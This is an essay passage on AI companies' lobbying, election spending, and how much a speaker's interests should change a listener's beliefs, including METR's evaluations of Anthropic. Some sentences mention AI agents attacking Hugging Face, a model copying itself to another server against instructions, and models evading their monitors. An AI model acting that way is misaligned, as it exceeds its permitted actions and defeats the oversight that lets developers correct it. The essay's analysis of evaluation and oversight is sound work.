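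Four of the five opposed SB 1047, a bill that didn't cover small developers. This doesn't refute Stigler, because a company has little to gain from a rule that exempts new competitors. But leaders who wanted to keep competitors out could have asked legislators to lower the thresholds, and their public complaints mostly went the other way. In June 2025 Anthropic's Jack Clark worried that RAISE could hurt smaller companies, though Alex Bores, one of its sponsors, replied that it didn't cover them. Newsom even criticised SB 1047 in his veto message for covering only the largest models, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

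A more careful version of the capture claim concerns rivalry among the largest AI companies. Meta published the weights of its models, the numbers that let anybody run and modify them, and a duty to control a model is much harder to meet once strangers have copies. SB 1047 might therefore have burdened Meta more than it burdened companies that kept their models closed. That could explain why Anthropic supported the bill. But OpenAI and Google would have had the same advantage, because they also kept their best models closed, and both opposed it. Elon Musk supported the bill although it would have covered his company, xAI. He had feared AI for years, but xAI was also behind OpenAI at the time and might have welcomed anything that slowed the leader.

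Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is weaker evidence about its motives than it seems. The company already published a safety framework, so the law cost it little, and the law stopped competitors from dropping their own frameworks to save money. Anthropic had also asked legislators to remove penalties from SB 1047 that could apply before any harm occurred, which would have made the bill cheaper for the company. Its opposition to the ten-year ban on state AI laws is harder to explain by self-interest, because the ban would have spared it the cost of complying with those laws, and opposing the ban put it at odds with the White House. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban in July 2025.

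The best evidence for the capture claim comes from May 2023, when Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Licensing is the classic way to keep competitors out, although Altman also asked the senators to spare small companies and open-source projects. Two years later he told another Senate hearing that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". A company using fear to obtain a licensing system would have been unlikely to campaign against one. ABC News reported that by September 2026 both Altman and Amodei were again asking for regulation and independent testing before release. Altman's position changed with the politics each time. In 2023 Congress was considering regulation, in 2025 a new administration was hostile to it, and by the autumn of 2026 OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

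### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A company can easily give speeches about danger, but a draft bill commits it to particular wording.

According to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The risk would also have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The imminence requirement is awkward for Anthropic because the loss of control it warns about might build up over months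 without a judge being able to call it imminent at any point.

Under the bill, independent evaluators would check developers' models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. In return, the bill would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, while leaving child-safety and civil-rights laws in place.

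The obvious comparison is the FRONTIER Act, a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found Anthropic's draft much weaker, mainly in three respects:

- It set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
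- The court would decide "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft did not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With state laws overridden, only Congress could make the rules stricter.

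Hashim also said the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. These are the dangers Anthropic talks about most, so the draft didn't only contain provisions that favoured the company.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a long reply by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said the draft turned ideas that Anthropic had published months earlier into a bill because policymakers wanted to see them in that form, and that the damage thresholds came from California law. He argued that courts should apply a meaningful standard because a government could abuse the power to halt a model, but that the standard should not be so high that the power was never used. He called the wording on state laws "not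 precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it. He added that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a bill that didn't constrain state or federal regulation.

This last point has some support. The FRONTIER Act overrides state laws on frontier AI, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) shows that an earlier version already did so for three years. A draft from Senate negotiators would also have overridden state laws, but it would have given AI companies a legal duty of care too (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Anthropic's proposal to override state laws was therefore not unusual, but it offered less in exchange than Congress was already considering.

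Cimino's reply had compared blocking a model to using emergency powers over unsafe workplaces and chemicals. Mowshowitz objected that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI could be impossible to undo. He thought the government should be able to stop a model before arguing the case in court. To him, Anthropic appeared to be putting its business interests first.

The terms support him, but they serve a different interest from the one in Andreessen's story. A new competitor could easily afford audits by evaluators who certify themselves. The draft protects a developer from the government and from stricter laws, which is a gain through A, with hardly any G. Hashim similarly describes the bill as the work of a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch" and trying to protect itself. A company could sincerely fear both AI and a president who dislikes it. The revised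 draft should help to show which fear matters more to Anthropic, since licensing the evaluators would leave the company somewhat worse off without giving a hostile president any new power to halt its models.

### Scepticism as a political tool

Claims that AI risk is exaggerated can also help companies get the rules they want. Seth Baum examined this possibility in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018). He thought that most scepticism about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was honest intellectual debate. But he expected large corporations to acquire a strong profit motive to play down the danger and avoid regulation. He also expected them to succeed if they tried, because the subject is uncertain and they could quote plenty of sincere sceptics. An unresolved argument is usually enough to delay a law, so they wouldn't need to persuade anyone that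 AI was safe.

Baum modeled his forecast on the tobacco industry. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss research linking smoking to disease, and decided to call for more research instead of attacking the findings directly. A tobacco company summarized the strategy in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product." Baum runs an institute that studies global catastrophes, so he has a professional stake in people taking such dangers seriously. His forecast about motives still looks reasonable, but he did not foresee that the heads of two leading AI companies would go to the United Nations to warn of the danger from AI.

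Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies have reversed the tobacco industry's strategy. Tobacco companies asked for more evidence of present harm, whereas AI executives emphasise a future harm so large that present ones look small. He observes that even the nuclear industry always minimised the risk of catastrophe. He thinks the AI companies' strategy worked in Europe. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had adopted. Later, he says, she pushed to weaken the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

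The order of events is poor evidence that the warning caused the weakening. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no special duties for developers of general-purpose models. Legislators added them while extinction was in the news, along with further duties for the riskiest models, so the act became stricter for the companies giving the warnings. The Commission proposed delaying and loosening parts of the act only in November 2025, more than two years after von der Leyen's speech. OpenAI's known lobbying in Brussels also relied on reassurance. In a 2022 paper for European officials, the company argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system.

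The tobacco comparison also has a weakness when people use it against AI sceptics. Doctors could count deaths from smoking in the 1950s, and the companies' files later showed what their executives had known. An AI takeover is a forecast with no deaths to count, so asking for more evidence is reasonable in a way that it wasn't for lung cancer. The comparison fits better where companies dispute harms that have already occurred. Kayser-Bril cites a 2026 trial in which experts for Meta and YouTube argued that there was too little evidence to blame the companies' products for addiction.

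### The race with China

"China will win" has become the most common argument against AI regulation in Washington. It has an advantage over casting doubt on the risk, because a legislator can accept that AI is dangerous and still vote against the rules. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI invoked competition with China while asking for relief from state laws and freedom to train models on copyrighted work. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in November 2025 that China was going to win, and complained that American states could produce fifty different sets of rules.

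The argument that a rule would let China overtake American developers holds only if the rule would slow those developers, the delay would be long enough to matter, and China would not slow down too. Suppose American companies are six months ahead. If they stopped for a year and China carried on, they would lose the lead, so the argument is a serious objection to a pause by one country. If a disclosure law delayed each of four models a year by three days, the companies would lose 12 days a year, so someone who uses the same argument against both measures has not considered the size of the delay.

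Companies also draw different conclusions about China according to what they sell. Nvidia wants to sell chips to Chinese customers, and Huang has argued that American export controls only encourage China to make its own. Anthropic doesn't sell chips and competes with Chinese developers, and Amodei has argued for tighter controls because they would keep America ahead. Both positions might be right for the reasons given, but each would also make money for the company. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, thinks the story of a race is overplayed, since both countries will have their own language models whatever happens.

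### Super PACs in the 2026 midterms

Both sides also tried to influence which legislators were elected. Super PACs are American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, mostly through two networks.

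Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national standard that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his co-founder, Ben Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave millions more to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that the group did not spend the money on elections.

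Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and wealthy individuals gave over $180 million to political groups before the midterms. It treats this spending as one industry drowning out the public. The public may well have had less influence than the donors, but the donors spent a good part of the money opposing each other, as the first and third of these races show.

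| Race | Leading the Future and allies | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, Republican | | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz, Democrat | $857,426 for Scott Singer, Republican | Moskowitz won |
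| Montana 1st District | $590,428 for Aaron Flint, Republican | | Flint lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | | $274,485 for Pete Ricketts, Republican | Ricketts won |

By Sledge's count, the New York primary took $21.3 million of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on primaries. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes a strategy of punishing lawmakers who push state AI rules. The strategy seems to have worked against Bores, who had co-written RAISE and lost, but a supporter of regulation still won the primary. Stan reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had spent $8.1 million on the race. Other legislators may still have learned that writing an AI law can attract well-funded opposition.

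In the general election the industry mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races. In South Carolina the spending became a campaign issue, and the winner, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Altman had conceded in October that AI money in politics was not working.

Overall win rates are a poor measure of what the money bought. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) explains that cryptocurrency groups, whose methods the AI groups copied, raise their win rates by spending small sums on preferred candidates who are certain to win. Her earlier tally, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that candidates the two industries supported had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. But more than two-thirds of the $250 million came from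 the cryptocurrency industry, so this result is weak evidence about AI money alone. Even an accurate count of wins wouldn't show that the money caused them.

The sources of the money are more informative than the results. Investors and Brockman, an OpenAI executive, funded candidates who would limit regulation, as one would expect from their financial interests. Brockman's donation went to a network seeking light regulation in the same year that Altman was asking for more regulation. Although the money was Brockman's own, a legislator could reasonably wonder which of them spoke for OpenAI. Amodei and Anthropic gave money to support rules that would bind Anthropic, but those rules would also bind its competitors, and the donations support the reputation for safety that helps the company sell its products.

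### Whether alarm strengthened the companies

Some critics think the campaigners helped the industry without meaning to. Marcus, who wants AI companies to take safety more seriously, argues that people who warned of imminent superintelligence gave the developers free publicity and persuaded governments that language models were vital to national survival. He suggests that what they told Washington is partly why the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was so aggressive in a dispute with Anthropic. Amodei had refused to let the American military use the company's models for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human in control. Hegseth then turned to OpenAI, which signed a contract that Marcus considers weak.

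Better evidence for this argument comes from before the companies were famous. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing an opponent, but OpenAI's founders did present it as a safer alternative to Google. Some people who were sincerely worried about AI, the "Baptists" in Yandle's terms, went on to acquire a commercial interest in it, as his "bootleggers" do.

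The case is weaker for the years since ChatGPT, because hundreds of millions of people used the product, and investors and generals could see for themselves what it did. Marcus also assumes that the campaigners had oversold the technology. Progress has since been faster than most experts and superforecasters predicted, which makes it harder to claim that governments took an interest only because someone exaggerated.

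Scherer argues in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* that if legislators accept that AI is about to transform everything, they will debate only how to manage the transformation, which favours the companies carrying it out. In Scherer's view, even Senator Bernie Sanders, a long-standing critic of big business, has adopted the industry's story by warning of mass unemployment and extinction. Scherer accepts that such deference would make sense if AI really were about to transform everything. His case that it isn't includes a 2025 study in which AI made programmers 19% slower, but that is poor evidence about the systems of late 2026. Sanders also doesn't fit the argument very well, since he concluded from the industry's story that the government should halt the construction of data centres.

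### Whose positions follow their interests

Andreessen Horowitz has the most consistent record. It opposed every one of these state laws, asked Washington to override such laws and paid for candidates who agreed. These positions suit a firm with investments across the industry. Meta and Google have also mostly wanted what would cost them least. Their praise for laws came late, as when Meta praised SB 53 after the governor had signed it. None of this shows that the companies' arguments are insincere, and Andreessen may believe the argument about China. But if all three companies had formed their views only from the evidence about AI, it would be a coincidence that they so seldom supported an expensive law.

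OpenAI's lobbying follows its interests more closely than its speeches do. It has warned of disaster and called for regulation, then opposed or tried to replace specific bills that would have bound it. Andreessen's story, in which a company frightens legislators to get a law passed, predicts the opposite.

Anthropic's positions match its interests least well. It accepted state laws that its competitors fought, and it opposed a ban on such laws even though the ban would have saved it money. These sacrifices were small, because the laws mostly required things it already did. When the power to block a model was at stake and Anthropic wrote rules of its own, it chose terms that would have protected it from both the states and the federal government.

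The milder laws suggest that companies have so far gained more by playing down AI risk than by warning about it. SB 1047 failed, and after industry lobbying Governor Hochul of New York cut RAISE's maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Warnings probably helped SB 53 and RAISE pass, but both laws exempt small competitors and put the compliance costs on the companies whose leaders gave the warnings.

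## How far a speaker's interests should change what you believe

A listener who knows that companies mostly lobby for what suits them can use the likelihood ratio to decide how much weight to give the next warning. The table applies this rule to three speakers, using invented numbers and a listener who starts at a probability of 10%.

| Speaker | Warns if the risk is real | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a warning | Belief after no warning |
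|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains by warning | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% | 3% |
| Has no stake | 80% | 20% | 4 | 31% | 3% |
| Loses by warning | 50% | 5% | 10 | 53% | 6% |

A belief of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying these by a likelihood ratio of 10 gives odds of 10 to 9, or about 53%. The third speaker misses half of the real dangers, but her warning should move the listener most because she almost never warns without cause. Her silence is weaker evidence than anyone else's. The first speaker's silence is as informative as the second's, since someone who profits from warnings and doesn't give one probably sees nothing to warn about.

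A number like 60% often reflects doubt about what sort of person is speaking. Suppose a listener thinks an executive is equally likely to be an honest judge, like the second speaker, or someone who would warn regardless. The chance of a warning is then 90% if the risk is real (the average of 80% and 100%) and 60% if it isn't (the average of 20% and 100%), the same figures as for the first speaker. The ratio between them is 1.5, compared with 4 for an honest judge, so an even chance that the speaker would warn regardless removes most of the warning's value. Averaging the two ratios, 4 and 1, would give 2.5, which is too high.

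If the listener becomes certain that the executive would have warned whether or not the danger was real, the ratio is 1 and the belief should be 10%. A listener who had taken the executive for an honest judge and gone up to 31% then drops by 21 points. The drop only undoes the earlier rise, so it gives no reason to go below 10%, even though it can feel like evidence against the danger.

The same arithmetic applies to reassurance. A campaigner whose salary depends on AI being dangerous may warn as often as the first speaker does. Her warnings then have a ratio of 1.5, but if she calls a model safe, the odds should move towards safety by a factor of 4 (40% divided by 10%). For an executive with a product to sell, the ratios might be reversed, with 1.5 for reassurances and 4 for admissions of danger.

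The ratios can be multiplied only if the speakers formed their judgments separately. Independent warnings from all three would have a combined ratio of 60 and raise the listener's probability from 10% to 87%. If all three had read the same alarming report, their agreement would be little stronger evidence than one warning.

### Taking someone's word and checking their argument

These ratios matter only as far as the listener relies on the speaker's word. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, argues that executives' motives reveal a little about how far to trust them but not much about the danger itself, and that readers should evaluate the arguments about how such machines would behave. That is good advice, but the page also appeals to a Nobel laureate, the most cited living scientist and hundreds of nervous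 researchers, whose testimony readers should weigh as they would anyone else's.

A proof that anyone can check line by line is equally good whoever wrote it, and the same is nearly true of an experiment that outsiders can repeat. The speaker's stake still matters for what they left out, as it did when drug companies published only their successes. How much an omission matters depends on the claim. If a company publishes a genuine record of a model copying itself to another server against instructions, then models can do that, even if the company withheld many records in which nothing happened. The record doesn't show how often it happens. "Our model never deceives its testers" is a claim about every test, so one hidden failure would refute it. Hidden results are therefore a bigger problem for reassurances of this kind than for demonstrations that something is possible. But showing that something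 is possible doesn't establish a 10% chance of extinction, which nobody can demonstrate and which rests mostly on judgement.

Many arguments about AI combine evidence with testimony. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved in the attack on Hugging Face, so readers don't have to rely on Amodei's account of it. His forecast of what a more capable swarm could do still depends on his judgement, so his stake is relevant when assessing it.

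People don't always make this separation. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying how rigorous each trial was and who had paid for it. Doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug if a company had funded the trial, and they discounted rigorous trials about as much as weak ones. Some discount is reasonable because sponsored trials often favour the sponsor. But doctors can see for themselves whether a trial's design is rigorous, and the better response to company funding is to ask what other trials the company ran.

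### When the cause of a belief counts against it

"You only believe that because you work there" is a debunking argument, an attempt to discredit a belief by explaining where it came from. The philosopher Roger White examined such arguments in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010). G. A. Cohen gave a well-known example. He had studied at Oxford, where most students accepted a sharp distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is, while most students at Harvard rejected it. Cohen suspected that he would have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard, and this bothered him.

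Roger White doubts that a belief's cause, by itself, does much to undermine it. Learning the cause often matters because it reveals something else, such as disagreement among equally able people who know the same arguments. Cohen could have learned of that disagreement by reading Harvard philosophers, without considering his own education. Katia Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2018) proposes that people should lower their confidence to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. They need not do so merely because they lack independent proof that they are right, since nobody has such proof for their most basic beliefs.

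Suppose a critic tells a researcher at an AI company that she fears extinction only because her colleagues do. If people who join that company come to share the fear 90% of the time when it is justified and 80% of the time when it isn't, her sharing it is evidence that the fear is justified, but with a likelihood ratio of only 1.125. She should then set her conviction aside and reassess the arguments. But if she fears extinction because she has tested unreleased models and watched them evade their monitors, her job has given her evidence that other people lack. The critic has to say whether she got her fear from her colleagues or from evidence she saw at work.

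An investor who thinks the danger is exaggerated can face the same challenge, since nearly everyone he spends time with agrees with him. If the explanation counts against both sides equally, the question depends on the remaining evidence. In practice, people tend to use such explanations only against their opponents. One check is to decide how much to discount a speaker's claims for their interests before knowing which side the speaker takes. A reader who thinks Amodei's shares in Anthropic make his warnings nearly worthless should say the same of Andreessen's reassurances, unless they can point to a reason why one man would have been more likely than the other to say something different if the facts were different. Readers should also consider the influence of their own jobs, friends and past public statements.

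### Disclosing a stake

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) found that making speakers reveal their interests can make things worse. In an experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance. Each guesser got a suggestion from an adviser who had seen the jar close up. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

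Advisers with an incentive to inflate their advice suggested about $20 on average when guessers didn't know about the incentive, and about $24 when guessers did. Guessers discounted the disclosed advice, but not by enough. Their average guess rose from about $17 to about $18 and became less accurate. The advisers may have exaggerated more to offset the discount they expected, or may have felt freer to exaggerate because the guessers had been warned.

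Disclosure worked better when advisers could avoid the conflict. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who would have to disclose a conflict of interest were more likely to turn it down. This suggests that disclosure rules could do the most good with academics and evaluators who are still deciding whether to take a company's money, and less with a founder whose stake everyone already knows about. Even after complete disclosure, a listener knows only that a stake exists, not whether the chance of a false warning is 20% or 60%.

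### Evaluators whom the company cannot veto

Stronger evidence supports changing who appoints and pays the judge. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly selected some factories for a different system. Each of these factories got a randomly assigned auditor, a central fund paid the auditor, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment made these changes together, it can't show which mattered most.

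AI companies have so far adopted only parts of this. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto METR's publication of its findings. Anthropic could still require redactions within categories agreed beforehand, and would itself decide what fell into them. The most detailed account of the terms, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), is in Japanese. It says that METR would not normally see customer data, legally privileged material or the internal design of the models, and that METR may say publicly how much access it got.

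That last right matters more than it may seem. Suppose an evaluator reports danger for 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, and the company blocks every report of danger. If the public knows that an evaluation took place, the missing report has a likelihood ratio of 4, so people learn as much as they would have from the report of danger. But companies also have commercial reasons to withhold reports. If this one also blocks half of the reassuring reports, the public will see no report for 90% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones, and the ratio drops to 1.5. If the public doesn't know that there was an evaluation, it learns nothing from the missing report.

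METR soon had to use a right of this kind. From August to October, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers go faster. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The terms it announced in October give it less power to redact, so this episode doesn't show how they will work.

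METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised METR. Because so much of the evidence is missing, readers mostly have to take METR's word for this. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR itself thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic broadly agreed, but its agreement adds little support, because the company was two weeks from selling its shares and had little reason to dispute a finding that its products were improving twice as fast.

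A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's report. Pip White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Liam Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. This seems a fair request, because a second reader with no competing product could check METR's reasoning without helping Anthropic's rivals.

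Critics also doubt that METR is independent enough. Writing before the October terms, Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access. Gyges adds that some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, which METR acknowledges. Money seems a smaller problem. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for the assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, directly, an arrangement closer to the old system in Gujarat. Anthropic says it would prefer a pooled fund or public money, neither of which exists yet.

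METR's record gives some reason to doubt the critics. In May METR (2026) published its view that one of Anthropic's risk reports had not adequately supported its conclusion. On 20 October, in a review that Anthropic still had the power to block, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. But it attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards, and doubted that the company's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. Anthropic redacted nothing. An evaluator that said only what Anthropic wanted would not have written this, but when a company can block reviews, the public sees only the ones it allows.

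A more basic problem, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that companies rarely make structured, standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and the science of measuring whether an AI system might seize control is at an early stage. The auditors in Gujarat had an agreed pollution limit and an instrument for checking it. METR often has to decide what to measure as well, so it is more important for the public to see METR's evidence than a pollution auditor's.

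### Committing to a prediction

People can also reduce the effect of a stake by saying beforehand what they expect. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, 2015) examined large, publicly funded American trials of heart disease treatments. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only two of 25 did. Other things changed in those years, including the standard of ordinary care, but the drop from 57% to 8% suggests that researchers had earlier been choosing whichever outcome looked best.

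Registered predictions let people test competing views about AI risk without first settling an argument about motives. Suppose a worried forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI agents will shut down a hospital network within two years, and a sceptic gives it 10%. If it happens, the odds should shift towards the worried forecaster's view by a factor of 6. If it doesn't, they should shift towards the sceptic's by a factor of 2.25 (90% divided by 40%). These factors are the same whoever employs the two forecasters. However, this method can't test predictions of extinction itself, and in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, people's short-range accuracy was almost unrelated to their long-range estimates.

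Someone other than the forecaster also has to check the forecaster's claims. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also called it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold Anthropic had set. Anthropic's public statement may have been accurate, but a reader would have taken it to mean that the figure was well below two.

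### Arguing the other side's case

Telling people to be fair does little, as Taber and Lodge's students showed, but a more specific instruction worked better in another experiment. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read studies on whether it deters murder. People told to be as unbiased as possible still favoured the studies that supported their views. Others had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had been the opposite, and this largely removed the bias. Someone reading a paper on AI deception can ask whether they would judge its methods the same way if they had produced the opposite result.

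Making the other side's argument aloud is a stronger remedy for bias, but it can also bias you toward that side. In *Self-Persuasion*, Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele (2022) studied international debating competitions, which assign experienced debaters to a side at random. The debaters came to believe factual claims that helped their side, and neither an hour of hearing the opposing arguments nor ten times as much money for accurate answers undid this. A campaigner or company spokesman who argues one side every week is presumably affected in the same way, without random assignment to balance it. Occasionally preparing the opposing case, well enough that an opponent would endorse it, should shift their beliefs in the other direction, though it may not bring agreement, as the adversarial collaboration on AI risk showed.
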